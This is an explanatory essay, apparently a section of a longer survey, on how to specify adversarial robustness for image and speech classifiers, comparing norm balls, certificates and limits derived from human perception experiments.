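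*The network gave 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images their stored label, both unaltered and after each of AutoAttack's four attacks, which could move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.*

The sentence makes no claim about several things that "robust to imperceptible perturbations" suggests.

- A different attack within the same budget might succeed on some of the 7,371 images.
- Changes outside the budget might fool the network without people noticing, such as a slight shift of the whole picture.
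- The stored label might not be correct throughout the ball. The team's own raters found attacked images that had moved into another category.
- Whether anyone could see the changes depends on the screen, the size of the picture and the viewing time, none of which the test specifies.

A certificate removes only the first of these gaps. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the same label at σ = 0.5, the certificate guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of 0.63 of that photograph. LipSim's certificates also limit changes by L2 distance, so they leave similar gaps.

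Changes that people notice, but that don't stop them from recognizing the image, can matter just as much in practice. In another example from the RobustBench tutorial, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of 1,000 thumbnails correctly under the heaviest setting of artificial fog. Three networks trained to withstand L∞ attacks classified only 22.0 to 38.8% correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur. The fog result shows that we can't predict from an L∞ score how a model will handle a particular change outside the ball.

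### The case for norm balls

Carlini and colleagues value norm balls for their precision, which has helped to expose defences that didn't work, because anyone can check whether an attack stayed inside the ball. Four defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, all from 2019 or 2020, classify between 0 and 1.35% of images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255. These failures would have been much harder to establish if the designers could have argued that the successful attacks were too visible to count. The ranking is exact enough to mark seven entries whose designers used a budget of about 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

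A fixed ball also makes results comparable over time. Mądry and colleagues' network, published at a conference in 2018, scores 44.04%, and the current leader scores 73.71% on the same test. The perturbation budget and the test images have not changed, so the difference reflects real progress on a well-defined problem, however that problem relates to human vision.

Training against changes inside one ball can also improve robustness to changes outside it. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. It classified 70.4% of images correctly under attacks with an L2 budget of 2, which is enough to change every value in an 8 by 8 patch by 37/255. Under attacks with an L1 budget of 75, enough to turn 25 black pixels white, it classified 46.7% correctly. These results come from attacks, so they guarantee nothing, but they suggest that the network learned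 more than how to resist small L∞ changes.

A norm ball works best as a minimum requirement. RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack at 8/255. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.52% to zero at 4/255. People still recognise nearly all such pictures, so these are real failures, and a better theory of perception is unlikely to change that. Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because the ball contains only a small part of the changes a model should withstand.

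This use depends on every image in the ball keeping the original label, which isn't always the case on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. A change of 4/255 is much less likely to turn one object into another in a photograph 224 pixels wide, although confirming that would require asking people. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack at several budgets, so readers can use the score at the largest budget they have reason to trust to preserve the label.

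## How could a robustness specification be built from human data?

A robustness specification defines which changes to an image must not alter a model's answer. To build one from human data, researchers must first decide what to ask people. They usually ask whether people can see the change, which is often the wrong question.

### Few attackers need to be invisible

Papers about small perturbations often give the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Attackers do often benefit from being hard to notice, for example because they have more time before anyone discovers the attack. But if they can't make an invisible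 change, they can make a visible one or start from a different picture.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, considers the usual reason for requiring invisibility, which is that someone would notice a visible change and report it. Borji replies that nobody watches most inputs. A company that verifies millions of faces automatically would defeat the purpose by having a person check each one. Borji therefore drops the limit on size. If g(x) is the label that experts give to x, and f is the model, then x′ is an adversarial example when

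g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

This definition covers rotation, blur and stickers as well as faint noise. It is hard to disagree with, but applying it requires a human label for each x′, and an attack algorithm may try thousands of candidates.

Which judgement matters depends on who will see or hear the altered input, as three attacks illustrate.

- Someone posts an intimate picture of another person to harass them, and has to get it past an automatic filter. Viewers must still recognise the person, but they don't mind visible changes and have no original to compare. This is a question of label preservation.
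- An advertisement contains a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door. Anyone in the room must find the advertisement normal, so the relevant judgement is suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues note that the attack makes sense only if the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud.
- Malware in a ballot printer adds faint noise to an empty bubble, as in the study by Kamal and colleagues. With other empty bubbles on the same page for comparison, this comes close to a visibility test.

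An attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack. Adversarial training tends to make this easier, because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues also tried obvious changes on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which withstands most L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled the network after a median of six attempts. Changing only the background, away from the digit's strokes, fooled it every time.

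Small perturbations are worth studying even without an attacker in mind. If a model changes its answer when the picture still plainly shows a panda, it must be relying on features that people ignore. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, and say that such errors are worth removing if possible. Borji agrees that the errors reveal a reliance on brittle features such as texture, whereas people rely more on shapes and edges, which small perturbations leave almost intact. The perturbations used to test for this can be visible, as long as they preserve the label.

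### Limiting what people can see

Where visibility does matter, as with the ballots, the most direct improvement on a norm ball is to measure a separate visibility threshold for each image. But if each threshold takes 100 trials and each image needs thresholds for ten kinds of perturbation, a test set of 10,000 images requires 10 million judgements, or more than 8,000 hours of work at three seconds each. Even then, the thresholds wouldn't establish how visible any other kind of perturbation is.

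An easier option is to compute the limits from the image. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that preserves smooth regions, where people would notice added speckle most easily. It also measures colour changes in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look equally large. The attack adapts to each picture using a general rule rather than a threshold measured for that picture.

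In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (2020), Zhao, Liu and Larson designed an attack that minimises CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a value below 1 generally means that people can't see the difference, and a value between 2 and 10 means that they see it at a glance. The formula lets an attack make larger changes to pixel values in the directions that people notice least. With the longest search, the attack's L∞ size was 6.6 steps, compared with 3.7 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its total colour difference was 33, compared with 54. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) adds that the attack can produce more confident mistakes, which also transfer better to other networks.

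The lower colour difference shows that the attack minimised its objective. Whether people notice the perturbation less depends on how well the colour-difference formula, CIEDE2000, predicts what they see. The formula compares two single colours and ignores what surrounds them. Making a mid-grey image 8 levels lighter gives a CIEDE2000 value of about 3 at every pixel. Making alternate one-pixel columns 8 levels lighter and 8 levels darker gives about the same value, although these stripes are slightly too faint for the average observer to see on an ordinary desktop screen. In tests by Hammou and colleagues, CIEDE2000 was no better than a plain pixel distance at predicting whether people detect grey stripes. It also did badly at matching the apparent contrast of grey, red–green and yellow–violet patterns, with an error of 0.59, against 0.03 for ColorVideoVDP.

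A specification could use a visible-difference predictor, such as ColorVideoVDP or HDR-VDP, as a constraint. For example, it could allow only changes to an image that people are predicted to detect less than 10% of the time on a given screen at a given distance. The threat model would then include the viewing conditions. These predictors use thresholds measured on real observers, but an attack could still search for images on which the predictor is wrong, as attacks on LPIPS do.

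### Using human accuracy as the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit at the point where a change begins to affect people's answers. About 2,000 online participants looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they contained a car. Some pictures were unaltered, and the rest had one of eight transformations, such as frost, blur, noise or a change of contrast, at strengths across the full range.

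Hu and colleagues measured the strength of a change with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original picture's information survives. Their scale is 1 − VIF, which runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss). A change also scores 0 if it improves the picture or if another formula predicts that people can't see it. They sorted the altered pictures by strength and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs, that point was 0.84. A model meets the requirement if it is as accurate on photographs with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals.

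A second requirement needs no correct labels, because it is based on the point at which people stop giving the altered picture the same answer as the original. For frost, that point was 0.91.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met any of the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised cars correctly in 99.6% of the original ImageNet photographs and 99.1% of the frosted ones. On CIFAR-10, a network called RLAT fell from 99.5% to 94.1%. RLAT ranked first of seven networks on JPEG compression in an existing corruption benchmark, but fifth by the new accuracy requirement. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to the benchmark's bias towards weak changes.

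This method uses far more human data than the others, and the data record how people categorize images, which matters more in most attacks than whether they can see the change. But the requirements cover only average accuracy over randomly chosen corruption strengths. They don't include a search for the worst frost pattern for a given photograph, so a model could meet them and still fail against an attacker.

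The method also has a statistical flaw. People's accuracy counts as unaffected until it drops significantly, so a smaller experiment tends to produce a wider limit. Suppose people are right about 95% of the originals. With 100 answers at a particular strength, their accuracy could fall to 91% without a significant result, whereas with 1,000 answers a fall to 93.5% would be significant. A better method would set the largest acceptable drop in advance, then require enough data to rule out a larger one. Fazlija and colleagues similarly fix their tolerance before testing attacks.

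VIF is a weak measure of visibility. Hammou and colleagues tested a version of it that scored 0.02 for detecting patterns on a plain field and 0.30 and 0.38 for masking, where a perfect metric would score 1. This is a limited problem for the frost requirement, because VIF only has to rank frosted pictures roughly correctly, and people's answers then determine the limit. It would be a much bigger problem if someone used 0.84 as the limit for an attack that could change a picture in any way.

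The limits are also specific to the task and the images. On CIFAR-10 thumbnails, the frost limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84, and people might tolerate less frost if they had to tell one model of car from another. Hu and colleagues accept that new kinds of images need new experiments. They argue that these take modest effort compared with labelling a training set, since 5,000 answers at 200 milliseconds each add up to about 1,000 seconds of viewing.

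### Measuring movement towards another category

Ramchandran Muthukumar and colleagues also aim to preserve the label, but they take the direction of a change into account. Their measure in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* is called projected displacement. It compares a photograph x with stored training photographs from every other category, 50 from each. The line from x to a stored photograph z is an "unsafe direction", because moving far enough along it turns x into a picture of something else. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, the threat of a change δ is

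the largest value, over all stored photographs z, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ · ‖z − x‖₂).

The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the picture towards z. Suppose a photograph of a cat is at an L2 distance of 100 from a stored photograph of a dog. Blending in 30% of the dog moves the cat picture 30 units towards the dog, so the threat is at least 30/50, or 0.6. Random noise of the same L2 size is equivalent under an L2 ball, but it barely moves the picture towards the dog or any other stored photograph, so its threat is close to 0.

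The recommended limit on the projected displacement threat is 1, which means the picture has moved halfway to a stored photograph. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, most common corruptions stayed below this limit on average, including many with a very large L∞ size. DreamSim separated these corruptions from changes of category about as well, but projected displacement needs no training on human similarity judgements. It can also use a mask that marks the object. In one example, the mask lowered the threat of a change confined to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78.

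The main human evidence in this specification is the labels on the training photographs. Muthukumar and colleagues treat the common corruptions as harmless, and support this by inspecting examples. They prove that if the measure used the true boundaries between human categories, no change with a threat of 1 or less would alter the correct label. Nobody knows those boundaries, so the formula places them halfway to the stored photographs. Two calculations show how much protection is lost as a result.

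The first concerns small changes to the object. The threat of a change can't exceed its L2 size divided by half the distance to the nearest stored photograph from another category. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, and in an example by Tramèr and colleagues, a change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. The threat of that change would then be at most 19/65, or about 0.3, so the measure would allow it unless a stored photograph from another category was within 38 of the original.

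Large changes can also have zero threat. With 1,000 categories there are 999 × 50 = 49,950 unsafe directions, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. At least 100,578 dimensions are therefore at right angles to every unsafe direction, and a change within them has no threat. The pixel range limits such changes but still allows heavy noise that could make the picture unrecognisable. The theory cannot count that as a failure, because it assumes that every picture has a true category.

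Muthukumar and colleagues attacked several robust classifiers within an L∞ budget of 16/255, then adjusted the attacked images to satisfy their own limit too. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. They conclude that the new limit removes unsafe changes. However, shrinking the set of allowed images can never lower true robust accuracy, whichever images it removes, so the higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the removed changes were unsafe. Because they adjusted the images only after the attack, an attack designed for the smaller set might also lower the 32% and 17% figures.

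### Asking people during the attack

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, have a person judge similarity instead of using a formula. An evolutionary algorithm produces a batch of altered images and hides those that the classifier labels the same as the original. The person picks the remaining images that look closest to the original, and the algorithm produces the next batch from those picks. The algorithm requires only the person's choices, so nobody has to quantify similarity.

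For some images the person made 180 choices, each time picking two of four candidates. When the algorithm could only darken the red, green and blue channels, three rounds of 20 candidates were enough. This much human work is manageable for a few attacks but not for a benchmark of 10,000 images.

To check that the result didn't depend on who was choosing, Salamati and colleagues had 20 people each pick the five closest images from sets of up to 20. On average, a person's selection differed from the group's by 0.73 choices, while a selection by L1 distance differed by 1.18. The researchers take this as evidence that people agree with one another, but we can't tell how strong the agreement was without knowing the sizes of the sets. People choosing at random would differ from the group by about 3.75 choices with 20 images, but by only 0.83 with six.

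The team also attacked MNIST networks trained to withstand L∞ changes. For a network trained at a budget of 0.1, the search found misclassified digits that people could still read in 73% of cases. A one-step gradient attack within the budget succeeded in 10%. The results show that the training gives little protection against readable digits outside the L∞ ball, but the two rates aren't a fair comparison of the attacks because the search had no limit on pixel distance.

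A person can also pick the closest image in a batch even when none looks very close. The method produces individual attacks and doesn't define a set to certify a model against, so it is better suited to checking a specification than to writing one.

### Hiding one sound under another

Attacks on speech recognition have used a model of human perception to limit their perturbations since at least 2018. *Dompteur* (2021) describes three facts about hearing that attackers exploit. Even in silence, people can't hear sounds below a certain level, which depends on the frequency. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. It also hides quieter sounds for a short time after it ends, and even just before it begins.

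*Disappeared Command* (2022) outlines how to turn this into a limit. The program measures how much power a recording has at each frequency and picks out the components strong enough to mask others. It then calculates how loud a neighbouring sound would have to be for people to hear it beside each masker, using the Bark scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as the ear separates them. It combines these levels with the threshold of hearing in silence to set a limit for each frequency at each moment, and the attacker keeps the added noise below that limit. Unlike a norm ball, this limit adapts to the original recording.

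Yao Qin and colleagues used masking to hide changes to speech recordings in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). The changes made a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as any full sentence the researchers chose, with a 100% success rate, and they report that a human study confirmed the changes were imperceptible. A second version of the attack, designed to work when played through a loudspeaker, succeeded in simulated rooms but not fully in real ones. They recommend the same approach for images, where nearly all research had relied on pixel norms.

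Listening tests, like tests on images, have to separate whether people still recognise the content from whether they notice the change. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners transcribed attacked recordings and also compared their sound quality with that of the originals. They recognised only the original words, so the recordings had kept their label. The quality ratings were still needed because listeners can recognise the original words and also hear the added noise. Transcriptions should also be interpreted with caution, since people in Lepori and Firestone's experiments could pick up more from distorted commands than their transcriptions suggested.

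The distortion measures researchers usually report are unreliable for sound as well as for images. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (2020), Jon Vadillo and Roberto Santana had 18 people judge recordings altered by adversarial attacks, and concluded that these measures are a poor guide to what listeners notice.

A specification based on a masking model still needs to state the playback conditions, because a sound file doesn't fix the volume, just as an image file doesn't fix the size on the screen. Turning up the volume can make noise audible that was previously too quiet to hear. It has less effect on noise masked by a louder sound, because both become louder together.

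### From measurements to an allowed set

None of these methods provides a complete specification, but a team could combine parts of them in the following order.

1. Choose the judgement. The team decides who will see the altered image and whether the claim concerns visibility, suspicion or the label.
2. Fix the viewing conditions, including the screen's brightness, the size of the picture in degrees, the viewing time, and whether the viewer has the original.
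3. Measure thresholds for varied images and perturbations. Forced-choice tasks suit visibility. For labels, participants need a "cannot tell" option.
4. Fit a measure to these thresholds and choose whose eyesight sets the limit.
5. Search for images at the edge of the allowed set that people are likely to notice or relabel.
6. Show those images to people who took no part in the earlier steps.

The choice in step 4 depends on what the set is for. Suppose thresholds for a certain pattern have a median of 1% contrast, and one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5. The most sensitive 5% of people see the pattern below about 0.5% contrast, while the least sensitive 5% need more than about 1.9%. A claim that nearly everyone would miss the changes has to use the 0.5% limit rather than the median. A defender who relies on human inspectors needs the 1.9% limit, because the model has to withstand any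 change that an inspector with poor sight might miss.

For labels, the set should stop before the most easily misled viewers change their answer. In each case the limit depends on unusual people, and small studies often include none of them. A team needs 59 randomly chosen participants to be 95% sure of including at least one from the most sensitive 5%. With six participants, as in the ballot study, the chance is about 26%.

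Step 5 is necessary because thresholds for hand-picked patterns don't cover the combinations that an optimiser will find. It also needs more than one search method. For example, a team that tested an LPIPS bound only with PPGD would have badly underestimated how visible the changes could be, because people notice the changes made by LPA far more often. The team should also look just outside the set for changes that people don't notice. If there are many, the limit is too strict in some directions, and a model could pass the test while remaining vulnerable to those changes.

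If people notice the changes in images at the edge of what the specification allows, researchers can tighten the measure and repeat the test. Each repeat needs new participants and new images, because a measure adjusted to one group's answers will look more accurate when tested on that group than it is for other people.

### What 300 trials can establish

Suppose the final test contains 300 independent trials and nobody detects a change. If the true detection rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a detection.

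This calculation assumes that people who see nothing never report a change. In a two-interval forced-choice task, they guess correctly half the time, so the best realistic result is about 150 correct answers out of 300. That result would still be compatible with people truly detecting the change in nearly 10% of trials. A yes/no task can produce zero detections, but it also needs some obvious changes, to confirm that participants report what they see, and some clean images, to measure false alarms.

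The trials also have to be independent, which they aren't if the same few people do them all. Suppose 3% of the population can see every change in the set and everyone else sees none. If ten people judge 30 images each, there is a 74% chance that the group includes nobody from that 3% and the test ends with no detections in 300 trials, although the true rate is 3%. Testing 300 people on one image each avoids this problem.

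Even a perfect experiment gives a bound only for images produced in the same way as those it tested. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered versions within an L∞ budget of 8/255, and no experiment can show people more than a tiny fraction of them. If one in 10,000 of the images that a search produces has a plainly visible alteration, a random sample of 300 will include none of them 97% of the time, but an attacker can look for one deliberately.

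A certificate can cover every image in a set because it is a proof about a known program. There is no comparable proof for human vision, so a specification built from human data would combine a guarantee about the model with a statistical estimate about people. To find mistakes in the specification, its publishers could invite researchers to submit images from the allowed set that people either recognize as altered or put in another category, much as RobustBench accepts stronger attacks. A single such image, confirmed by enough viewers, would show that the limit needs correcting.
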